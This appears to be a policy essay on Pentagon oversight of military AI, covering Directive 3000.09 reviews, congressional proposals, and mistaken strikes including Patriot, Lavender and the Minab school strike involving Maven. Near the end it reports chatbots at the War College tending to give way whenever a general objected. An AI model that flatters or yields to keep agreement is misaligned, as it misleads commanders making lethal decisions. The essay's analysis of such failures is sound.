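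Allen proposed that the officials approve the retraining process as well as the weapon. They would judge how developers collect new training data and how testers decide whether an update is reliable enough. They would also list in advance which new features require another full review. He compared this to how the car industry handles software updates.

The proposal fits the 2023 wording quite well. An approval lapses only when a change falls outside its scope, so the officials could include a retraining procedure in the scope. But developers can follow a good procedure and still produce a worse model, so the protection comes mostly from the tests at the end of the procedure. Someone independent of the developers would have to keep those tests secret and up to date, and have the power to stop a release.

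The program itself first judges whether a modified weapon is close enough to the old one not to need a senior review. The directive provides for a record when a program claims one of the exemptions, but not when it makes this judgement. A working group with members from across the department can advise if a service asks, but a program office that doesn't think retraining changes the algorithm has little reason to ask. If the same recogniser only suggests targets to an operator, its developers can retrain it as often as they like without a senior review, subject to the ordinary testing rules.

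### Has any weapon been through the review?

In 2022, Allen wrote that no organisation in the department had tried to get a weapon through senior review, which he took as strong evidence that the review was rigorous. But his examples suggest that some officers may not have sought permission to build autonomous weapons because they thought the weapons were banned. Others may have designed their weapons to fit an exemption.

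Since then, the department has said very little. In September 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

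Just Security found no reports as of July 2026 that the military had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no statement that it had not. The article adds that, on a natural reading of the directive, the military does not currently authorise such weapons. That comes close to Pelini's mistake, because the directive sets out how officials can approve such a weapon, not whether they have.

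The number of approvals since 2022 could therefore be zero or a dozen. There is also no public example of how the officials have interpreted "substantially differ" after a model was retrained.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It left the Pentagon to decide which of these aims would guide the update.

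Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, wrote to Secretary Hegseth a week later, worried that a rushed revision would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Among his six questions, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when decision support systems recommend the targets. He asked whether the department had studied whether adversaries might deliberately cause an accident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops autonomous weapons, had anyone assigned to analyse civilian harm.

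Gallego's question about deliberate accidents is a good one to ask about learned systems, because an enemy can look for inputs that a model gets wrong. An enemy who found a pattern that makes a recogniser label an ally's truck as a launcher might prefer using it once, on the ally's territory, to hiding launchers with it. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. The week after he sent the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not yet heard back.

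The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December. It has moved ahead with its other plans for autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department wants it operating by October 2027. The command's approved mission includes building uncrewed systems rapidly. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers in robotics, talks with Congress and choosing a commander, but not the directive. For now, officers planning for the new command have to work from the 2023 directive, which they know the president wants changed.

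### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think the revision will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June order, they observe that people still picture a drone or a missile when they read the term. But software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones could soon select and engage targets in exactly the sense the directive describes. They would count any "agent" that can do this without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it sits inside a munition or runs on a server.

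Their reasoning is sound. If a program on a server chooses a target and orders an armed drone to attack it, a review of the drone alone might show that it carries out every order flawlessly, but would miss the program that made the choice.

The change would cover less than it seems to, however. Their definition excludes systems in which a human intervenes, and most current targeting software only recommends targets to a person, who decides. Elsewhere they describe the scope more broadly, as any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that only drafts a target list. Reviewers would have much more work under the broader description.

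The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill takes the broader approach. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The guidelines would probably cover the general's recogniser even on an unarmed drone, where the current directive doesn't apply to it.

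Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that the many specialists on a traditional planning staff check one another, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Such rules would deal with a weakness in relying on an operator's approval. If the operator accepts almost everything the software recommends, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous even though the software is making most of the choices.

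### What Congress might put into law

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would put the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it without Congress. As Liang describes the text, it would also require weapons to let operators supervise them, provide ways to intervene or end an attack, and include fail-safes for manual control. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

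The requirement for supervision could conflict with the reasons soldiers want autonomous weapons, partly because jamming can cut the radio link an operator needs to intervene. The current directive allows a weapon that can't finish its attack as intended to break off by itself. If lawyers read the Senate text as requiring a working link throughout, it would be much stricter than present policy.

The committee also wants weapons to keep records of target selection data and "logic". For the Harpy, the record could be which library entry matched the signal. A learned recogniser has no comparable rule to record. Its developers could store the picture, the scores for each label and the version of the weights. Investigators could then repeat the calculation, but the stored data wouldn't explain it in words.

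The committee's central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would be more useful for learned systems. If several units reported that a recogniser had mistaken buses for launchers in fog, analysts could see the pattern before anyone was killed. The committee makes the director of operational testing responsible for checking performance, but according to Liang, the Pentagon has cut the director's proposed budget by two-thirds.

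Writing the review into law would not clear up the confusion over humans in the loop. The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS notes that it doesn't define such judgment, though the design requirements rule out some readings. Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), who lead three AI advocacy groups, asked the committees for language that "keeps humans in control of lethal decisions". Even with that wording, a general could fairly ask whether choosing the valley and the two-hour window is enough control.

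Lawmakers disagree more about how fixed the rules should be than about whether they are needed. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy can be outdated six months after it is written. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said it was written to adapt to new technology and that he was not very worried about the coming revision. He still thought it could be useful for Congress to write human decision-making about force into law.

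The bill had stalled by the summer. A motion to begin Senate debate failed on 14 July, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) could still compare the bill passed by the full House only with the Senate committee's text.

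### Would a faster review help?

Advocates of faster approval argue that waiting is dangerous too. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But their paper also states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has only come closest, so Russia's lead may be smaller than they suggest. Their recommendation is modest despite the strong language. They want American forces to experiment in their own exercises and systematically analyse where the systems fail. The directive already excludes exercises from its definition of fielding.

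The administration has asked for $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225 million the year before, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*. If even a small part of that budget produces weapons that need senior review, the review process could also become a bottleneck, because it relies on the signatures of a few very busy people.

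It is far from clear that the review has delayed any weapons so far. Allen reports that none had entered it by 2022. Counter-drone weapons have been slow to reach troops, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". But many of those weapons are exempt from senior review, so much of their delay must have other causes, such as ordinary purchasing rules or officers who believe that the directive forbids the weapons. Explaining the exemptions to people in Pelini's position would speed up delivery without weakening any safeguard.

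Stricter review also has drawbacks. Three senior officials can't examine every new set of weights, and if they tried, they would probably sign whatever their staffs gave them. They could instead focus on the limits a weapon must meet and on who checks each update, as Allen suggested, and call for a full review when the targets or the environment change.

The Pentagon could make this argument easier to settle by publishing how many weapons have entered the review, how long each stage took and how many the officials rejected. It could do this without naming the weapons.

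## Did misunderstanding of AI cause mistaken strikes?

Senior review is meant for weapons that choose their own targets, but in most of the mistaken strikes that critics blame on computers, an officer gave the order after seeing something on a screen or hearing about it from someone who had. Judging whether a misunderstanding of the system caused the mistake requires knowing what the system displayed, what the officers believed about it, who authorised the strike and what investigators later found.

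The two oldest cases involved the Aegis combat system on the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot air defence system in 2003. Both systems processed radar tracks by rules that programmers had written, rather than by machine learning. The cases are still worth examining because official inquiries established what was on the screens.

### Patriot crews trusted a wrong label

Patriot batteries shoot down aircraft and missiles from the ground. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

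The British Board of Inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering many countries' missiles rather than just the few that Iraq might have. The jet's friend-or-foe transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery was also working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived, so nobody outside it could correct the classification of the jet as a missile. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms.

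A January 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to examine each track. But in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare mislabelling was likely to happen eventually.

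The crews showed automation bias when they trusted the label, but the Army had taught them to do so. The people who wrote the training and the firing rules most needed a better understanding of the system.

### The Vincennes crew misread a correct track

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers gave the order after his crew told him that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

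Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily inside a commercial air corridor while broadcasting a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led crew members to distort the data without realising it. He also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis's data.

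This was probably not algorithm aversion, since nobody on the ship seems to have decided that the computer was unreliable. Some of what the crew saw was also misleading. One operator reported a military code, possibly because he had left his equipment set to query the area around the airport, where it could pick up another plane's signal. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it off a small screen and call it out. An officer warned that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

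### Lavender and the errors commanders accepted

Unlike Aegis and Patriot, Israel's Lavender program appears to use machine learning. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Its developers had trained it on data about known militants, and it looked for similar features, such as changing phones often, in everyone else. Early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

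About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

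The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both descriptions of the software could fit a database that includes a score, but the two accounts of how officers used it are incompatible. Abraham's sources are unnamed, but there were six of them and their account is detailed.

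If the officers are right, the rarity of militants in the population doesn't distort the 90 percent figure, because staff sampled only people the program had already marked. The margin of error would also be fairly small, at about 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 300.

However, the figure applies only to one cut-off score at one time. An officer told Abraham that the number of names kept changing because it depended on where the army set the cut-off. Lowering it adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the share of correct names should fall. A militant may also give a phone to a relative, who then becomes the target. Anyone who treated 90 percent as a fixed property of Lavender was making the software assumption.

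But the commanders approved the lists knowing that about one name in ten was wrong. That is about 3,700 of the 37,000 names, though the army did not bomb everyone listed. Abraham's sources also said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful.

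Suppose officers order 100 strikes on junior militants, with a limit of 15 bystander deaths per strike, and ten of the targets are the wrong men. The strikes could kill those ten men and up to 1,500 bystanders. A program that never misidentified anyone would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and up to 160 of these deaths. Reducing the limit from 15 to five would prevent up to 1,000. These are upper limits, not estimates of what happened, but they suggest that the errors and deaths commanders were willing to accept mattered more than how quickly officers approved strikes.

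### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Early reports put the death toll above 170. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts between 157 and 168 dead, at least 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in April.

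The United States almost certainly carried out the strike, though it had not formally accepted responsibility by June. Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike". He also called the school site an active base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

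The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite pictures show that it was walled off from the base by about 2016 and later had brightly painted walls and a sports field. According to the New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. The missile therefore seems to have hit the location the officers chose.

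Less is known about why the building was on the list. One person told the Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot in the same area, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A three-star commander usually approves such targets, but the Post could not establish who had approved this one.

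### What Maven did in the war

Project Maven began in 2017 by searching drone footage, but the version the Pentagon used in Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System, does much more. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it combines radar signals, imagery and communications in one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack and with which weapons. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems to do this.

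During the planning for the Iran campaign, Maven also suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's sources. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Cooper called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. After 38 days, American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets, by the White House's count.

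Accounts differ on what Claude, the language model built into Maven, contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scans and summarises documents. The narrower descriptions are more convincing, since 1,000 is also the number of targets struck that day and The Decoder may have mistakenly attributed that figure to Claude.

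The only widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven are old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Air Force Times repeated these figures in March 2026 but gave none for the current version, which may be much more accurate.

Even a current accuracy figure would explain little about Minab, because these figures measure how well software recognises objects in images. A program that recognised every tank would still have listed a school as a naval building if it took the label from an old record.

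### Old records and a missed note

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

In 2019, an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database entry. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Kaine's office, a senator complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The letter relies on public reporting, so it doesn't confirm the story independently.

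Extra reviews add little if every reviewer starts from the same outdated entry. Albergotti describes a similar weakness in the last check, when human reviewers look over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images over time, but a reviewer who sees only an old picture of a naval base has no reason to ask.

Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list, and the evidence mostly supports this. Albergotti also suggests that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible only if somebody had set up the software to run the search and compare the result with the target list.

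Some of those involved may have known that the records were old. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The allegation is specific, but it comes from unnamed people. If it is true, the commanders did not need to understand AI to see the danger.

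The military also had fewer people to catch the mistake. Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official had reviewed the Minab site. ProPublica traces these cuts to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". The reporting doesn't suggest that leaders cut the team because they expected Maven to do its work. If they had, misunderstanding of AI would be a much bigger factor in the mistake.

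### What staff expected Maven to notice

The strongest evidence of a mistaken belief about Maven also comes from Bloomberg's September investigation, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline overstates the findings. The officials listed outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had published no conclusion.

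Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag the old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. They could have thought of it as a colleague, since an experienced analyst might well ask why nobody had looked at the site for years. But many ordinary databases also warn users when a record has expired, so they could equally have thought of it as one of those. It is unclear from Bloomberg's account, as Erfan summarises it, which they had in mind, or whether anyone had told them that Maven made such checks.

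Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as close to an admission. The addition suggests that the check was feasible, but it doesn't show that Palantir had ever promised to provide it.

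This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases contained warnings, perhaps Maven did not display them to the staff who relied on it. Or the staff may have seen nothing unusual while the commanders above them knew about the warnings and went ahead. A better understanding of Maven could have helped in the first case, but in the second it would have made little difference to the commanders who could have stopped the strike.

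Officials' accounts of AI's role seem to have changed between March and September. In March, officials told the New York Times that they thought the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, other officials were citing overreliance on AI. Both accounts could be true if people, rather than Maven, chose the school and trusted Maven to catch any mistake. Klare goes further, writing that a preliminary assessment found the school on an "AI-generated target list", but he gives no source and also calls AI's role unclear.

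The full investigation could resolve much of this. A general from outside Central Command led it, and the findings reached Central Command in April. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual detailed intelligence review of the strike, but a US official told CNN that the investigation was intended to replace that review. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*).

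### Would a better understanding have changed the decisions?

As with the failed purchases, misunderstanding AI caused a mistaken strike if people who understood the system perfectly would have decided differently with the same deadline, data, staff and rules.

| Case | Would understanding the system have helped? | What else could have prevented the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A little | Altitude on the main displays, more time |
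| Patriot, 2003 | Probably | Narrower criteria, a working link to other units |
| Lavender, from 2023 | For some targets | Stricter limits on errors and civilian deaths |
| Minab, 2026 | Possibly | A corrected record, a check of recent imagery |

Patriot is the clearest case of misunderstanding, although it did not use machine learning. Officers who knew how broad its criteria for identifying missiles were, and how few missiles Iraq was firing, could have told crews to expect false alarms and to wait before firing when it was safe to do so. The Board of Inquiry thought a short delay might have prevented the shootdown, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it turned.

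The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a useful comparison for Minab. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. The same kind of mistake happened without Maven or any language model, so old data and misplaced trust in an earlier check are enough to explain Minab too.

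AI could still have contributed to mistaken strikes by increasing the number of strikes. If one target record in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, a force that hits 100 targets would hit 0.2 such buildings on average, and one that hits 1,000 would hit two. Craig Jones, who studies the role of military lawyers, told Angelo that AI multiplies errors "by orders of magnitude" (*Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, 2026). In this example, errors grow only in proportion to strikes, but they would grow faster if officers also had less time to check each target.

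How much less time they had is uncertain. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla divides a day by about 500 targets and estimates that each received just under three minutes. This assumes that one person handled every target in turn, but many people worked at once, and Central Command had prepared fixed targets like the Minab base in advance.

Time pressure looks less decisive under a different calculation. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a target record with a recent satellite picture, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or just over eight hours for a team of 20, and the planners had weeks. Some sites would need much longer, and analysts can't always tell from above what a building is for, but the Minab school's painted playground was a clue.

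Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career field, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If Central Command's staff had understood Maven better, they might have made the checks themselves. Whether better understanding would have saved the school depends largely on whether the commander who approved the strike knew how old the record was.

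## What helps leaders judge AI systems more accurately?

The commander who approved the Minab strike could have learned the record's age in several ways. A course might have taught officers to ask when anyone last checked a site, the targeting screen might have displayed the date, or a rule might have barred strikes on sites that nobody had checked for a year. Central Command could also have planted an outdated record in an exercise to see whether anyone noticed.

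Each remedy addresses a different problem. Education can correct a wrong mental model, such as the belief that a recognition system tested in summer will do as well in snow. A summary of test results helps officers who know that conditions matter but don't have the figures. Rules of use protect people who have no time to consider conditions or test results. Testing people, data and software together can find faults in how they interact. The evidence for all of these remedies is limited, and no published experiment seems to have shown that any of them improved a senior leader's decisions about AI.

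### What leaders are taught

The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy put senior leaders in their own category, "Lead AI", separate from the people who build or operate systems. What they learn now seems to depend largely on where they serve. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment guide from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), asks each organisation how it plans to raise AI literacy at all levels, "including senior leadership", and how it measures whether training works. An organisation could answer the second question with attendance figures, which would not show whether leaders had learned anything.

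The United States also launched the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI and those who approve its use. Both groups should understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration doesn't define how much understanding is enough or call on states to test for it.

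Auditors have examined staffing more than learning. In 2023, GAO found that the Department of Defense couldn't fully identify who worked on AI or which posts needed AI skills, and still had to develop a qualification program. The department planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no update. In October 2026, GAO reported workforce problems in the department's responsible AI effort, which is meant to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, when the department was reporting 378 uses of AI. These shortages affect the specialists a general might ask for advice, but don't show how well the general would understand a test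 report.

Some reformers want to teach soldiers what a probability means. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an essay by a military pilot and a data engineer, imagines a soldier whose drone rates a group of men as 59 percent likely to be hostile. One soldier might treat that as a coin toss and another as near certainty. If the figure is right, a platoon that struck ten such groups would on average hit about four that were not hostile. The essay recommends classes in statistics and psychology, and "application translators", technically trained soldiers who would explain the software to their units.

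Teaching officers probability helps only if the displayed figure is well calibrated. An officer who had learned to read "90 percent" as nine in ten would have trusted the Air Force's overconfident recogniser more than an officer who ignored the number. The classes would also have to teach officers to ask how often labels with that score had been right in similar conditions.

The research organisation RAND has proposed "stackable certificates" to build officers' AI skills over time (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). Certificates may suit such a fast-changing subject, but they usually show only that someone passed a course.

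No published study appears to have measured whether such a course changes senior leaders' judgement, and the West Point study didn't test this. A war college could test it cheaply by randomly assigning officers to take the course in autumn or spring. Between the two courses, both groups would predict a recogniser's accuracy in several conditions, and researchers would compare their predictions with the real results. The recogniser should do well in some of those conditions, because otherwise a course that only made officers more pessimistic about AI would seem to have improved their judgement.

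Leaders may learn more from taking part in tests than from lectures. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A general who wrote down a prediction before each trial would soon find out how accurate those predictions were. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback every day and tend to be well calibrated.

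### A one-page test summary

Even a well-taught commander can't remember the test results for every system the staff uses. A single page could hold what matters most. For the general's recogniser, it might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Vehicle recogniser, version 7 | |
|---|---|
| Tested use | Marks possible launchers for an analyst to check |
| Last retraining | 14 September 2026 |
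| Tests since then | Stored pictures rerun on 21 September; last exercise with analysts was in March, on version 5 |
| Known failures | Labels long buses as launchers in fog; misses launchers under striped netting |
| Not tested | Night, heavy snow, any other camera |
| Tester | Operational test agency, using pictures the developer has never seen |

| Condition | Launchers found | Other vehicles wrongly flagged | Alarms to expect from 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers |
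|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, side view | 380 of 400 (95%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | About 10 right, 10 wrong |
| Summer, overhead | 85 of 100 (85%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | About 9 right, 30 wrong |
| Light snow | 42 of 60 (70%) | 12 of 150 (8%) | About 7 right, 79 wrong |
| Fog | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | About 6 right, 99 wrong |

The developer could truthfully summarise the same trials by reporting that the recogniser finds 89 percent of launchers (519 of 580). That figure mostly reflects performance on side views in summer, which made up 400 of the 580. A commander who relied on it when using the recogniser in light snow would expect to miss about one launcher in ten but would miss three in ten, and would have no warning that more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

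The raw counts also matter because, with only 20 launchers tested in fog, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 40 and 80 percent. The entry for untested conditions is probably the most useful one for a commander planning a night operation.

Single figures have misled armed forces before. In Vietnam, the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead (Gallitelli, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*). Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the measure effective. Developers and program managers who want approval have a similar motive to choose easy test images, so an independent test office should fill in the page.

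Officers would probably act on such a page, since West Point cadets followed advice more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That is a reason to update the page after every retraining.

### Rules about time and place

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and in what context staff may use decision support systems, and that they be able to reverse that decision as conditions change. Before deciding, they should ask how well defined the system's purpose is, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what its operators and software can do together. CSET gives the example of the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that crews allow to fire autonomously only under strict conditions.

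A commander might allow the recogniser to be used only on side views in summer. The commander's order could also tell analysts to stop using it if ten or fewer of the last 40 alarms they checked were right. In the approved conditions, about half should be right, so chance alone would trigger this rule only once or twice in a thousand batches of 40. In light snow, where fewer than one alarm in ten is right, the rule would almost certainly be triggered. It could also be triggered because the enemy had moved its launchers away, so analysts would still have to find out what had changed.

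A rule like this protects the unit even if its officers believe that the recogniser works equally well everywhere, but the person who writes the rule has to know that it doesn't. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that only analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Commanders may therefore have to write their own rules for it.

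CSET also wants operators to qualify through classroom study and practice. Operators whose systems support lethal decisions might have to pass an exam before their commander declared them qualified. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, already has a training program that certifies users. Under CSET's proposal, leaders would recertify whole units frequently, and a responsible AI officer in each unit would report failures to a central repository. Testers could use those reports to update the list of known failures on the summary page.

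Senior officers may need safeguards against misusing AI as much as operators do. CSET warns against giving a senior commander a language model meant to summarise reports for trained intelligence officers, because the commander may lack the background to spot an error or an invented detail.

These recommendations are easy to adopt because they draw on practices that armed forces already know, such as safety officers and special instructions for a mission. However, CSET doesn't offer a trial showing that qualified operators make fewer mistakes with AI.

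### Judging people, data and models together

A test summary would be much harder to write for a planning tool, because nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work, whereas an analyst can check whether an object labelled "launcher" really was one. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a meaningless correlation. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

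C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs research at the Army War College, proposes judging people, data and models together by how well they fit the situation they have to deal with. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, begins with software that flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley. They are too far apart for a defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. This example can illustrate the three kinds of fit he wants to measure:

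- Representational fit is how well the arrangement finds and presents relevant information. In the valley, the staff should be able to see that the spacing is unusual, how old the pictures are and how uncertain the software is.
- Inferential fit is how good its explanations are. The vehicles could be a feint, or they could be protecting air defences. The staff would list both possibilities, along with the possibility that the spacing means nothing, and score each against the evidence. Radar signals nearby would favour air defences.
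- Adaptive fit is how well it supports decisions and learns from the results. If a drone finds that the vehicles are inflatable decoys, both the staff and the software should treat the next such formation differently.

Pfaff wants staffs to repeat the scoring in every decision cycle and watch for a decline. One of his measures is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of targets found):

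F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The launcher detector that found nine launchers in ten had an F1 score of 0.90 in its trial. Its score would fall to about 0.15 in the field because launchers were rare there, even though the detector itself was no worse.

Other measures in the framework rely on opinion. Pfaff acknowledges that an explanation's value as a guide to action may be subjective, because it depends on how much risk the commander will accept. He also wants to measure "cognitive resonance", meaning how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. This measure could reward flattery, because a chatbot might score very well by giving way whenever a general objects, as the four chatbots at the War College tended to do. Pfaff sets no pass marks and reports no trial of the framework.

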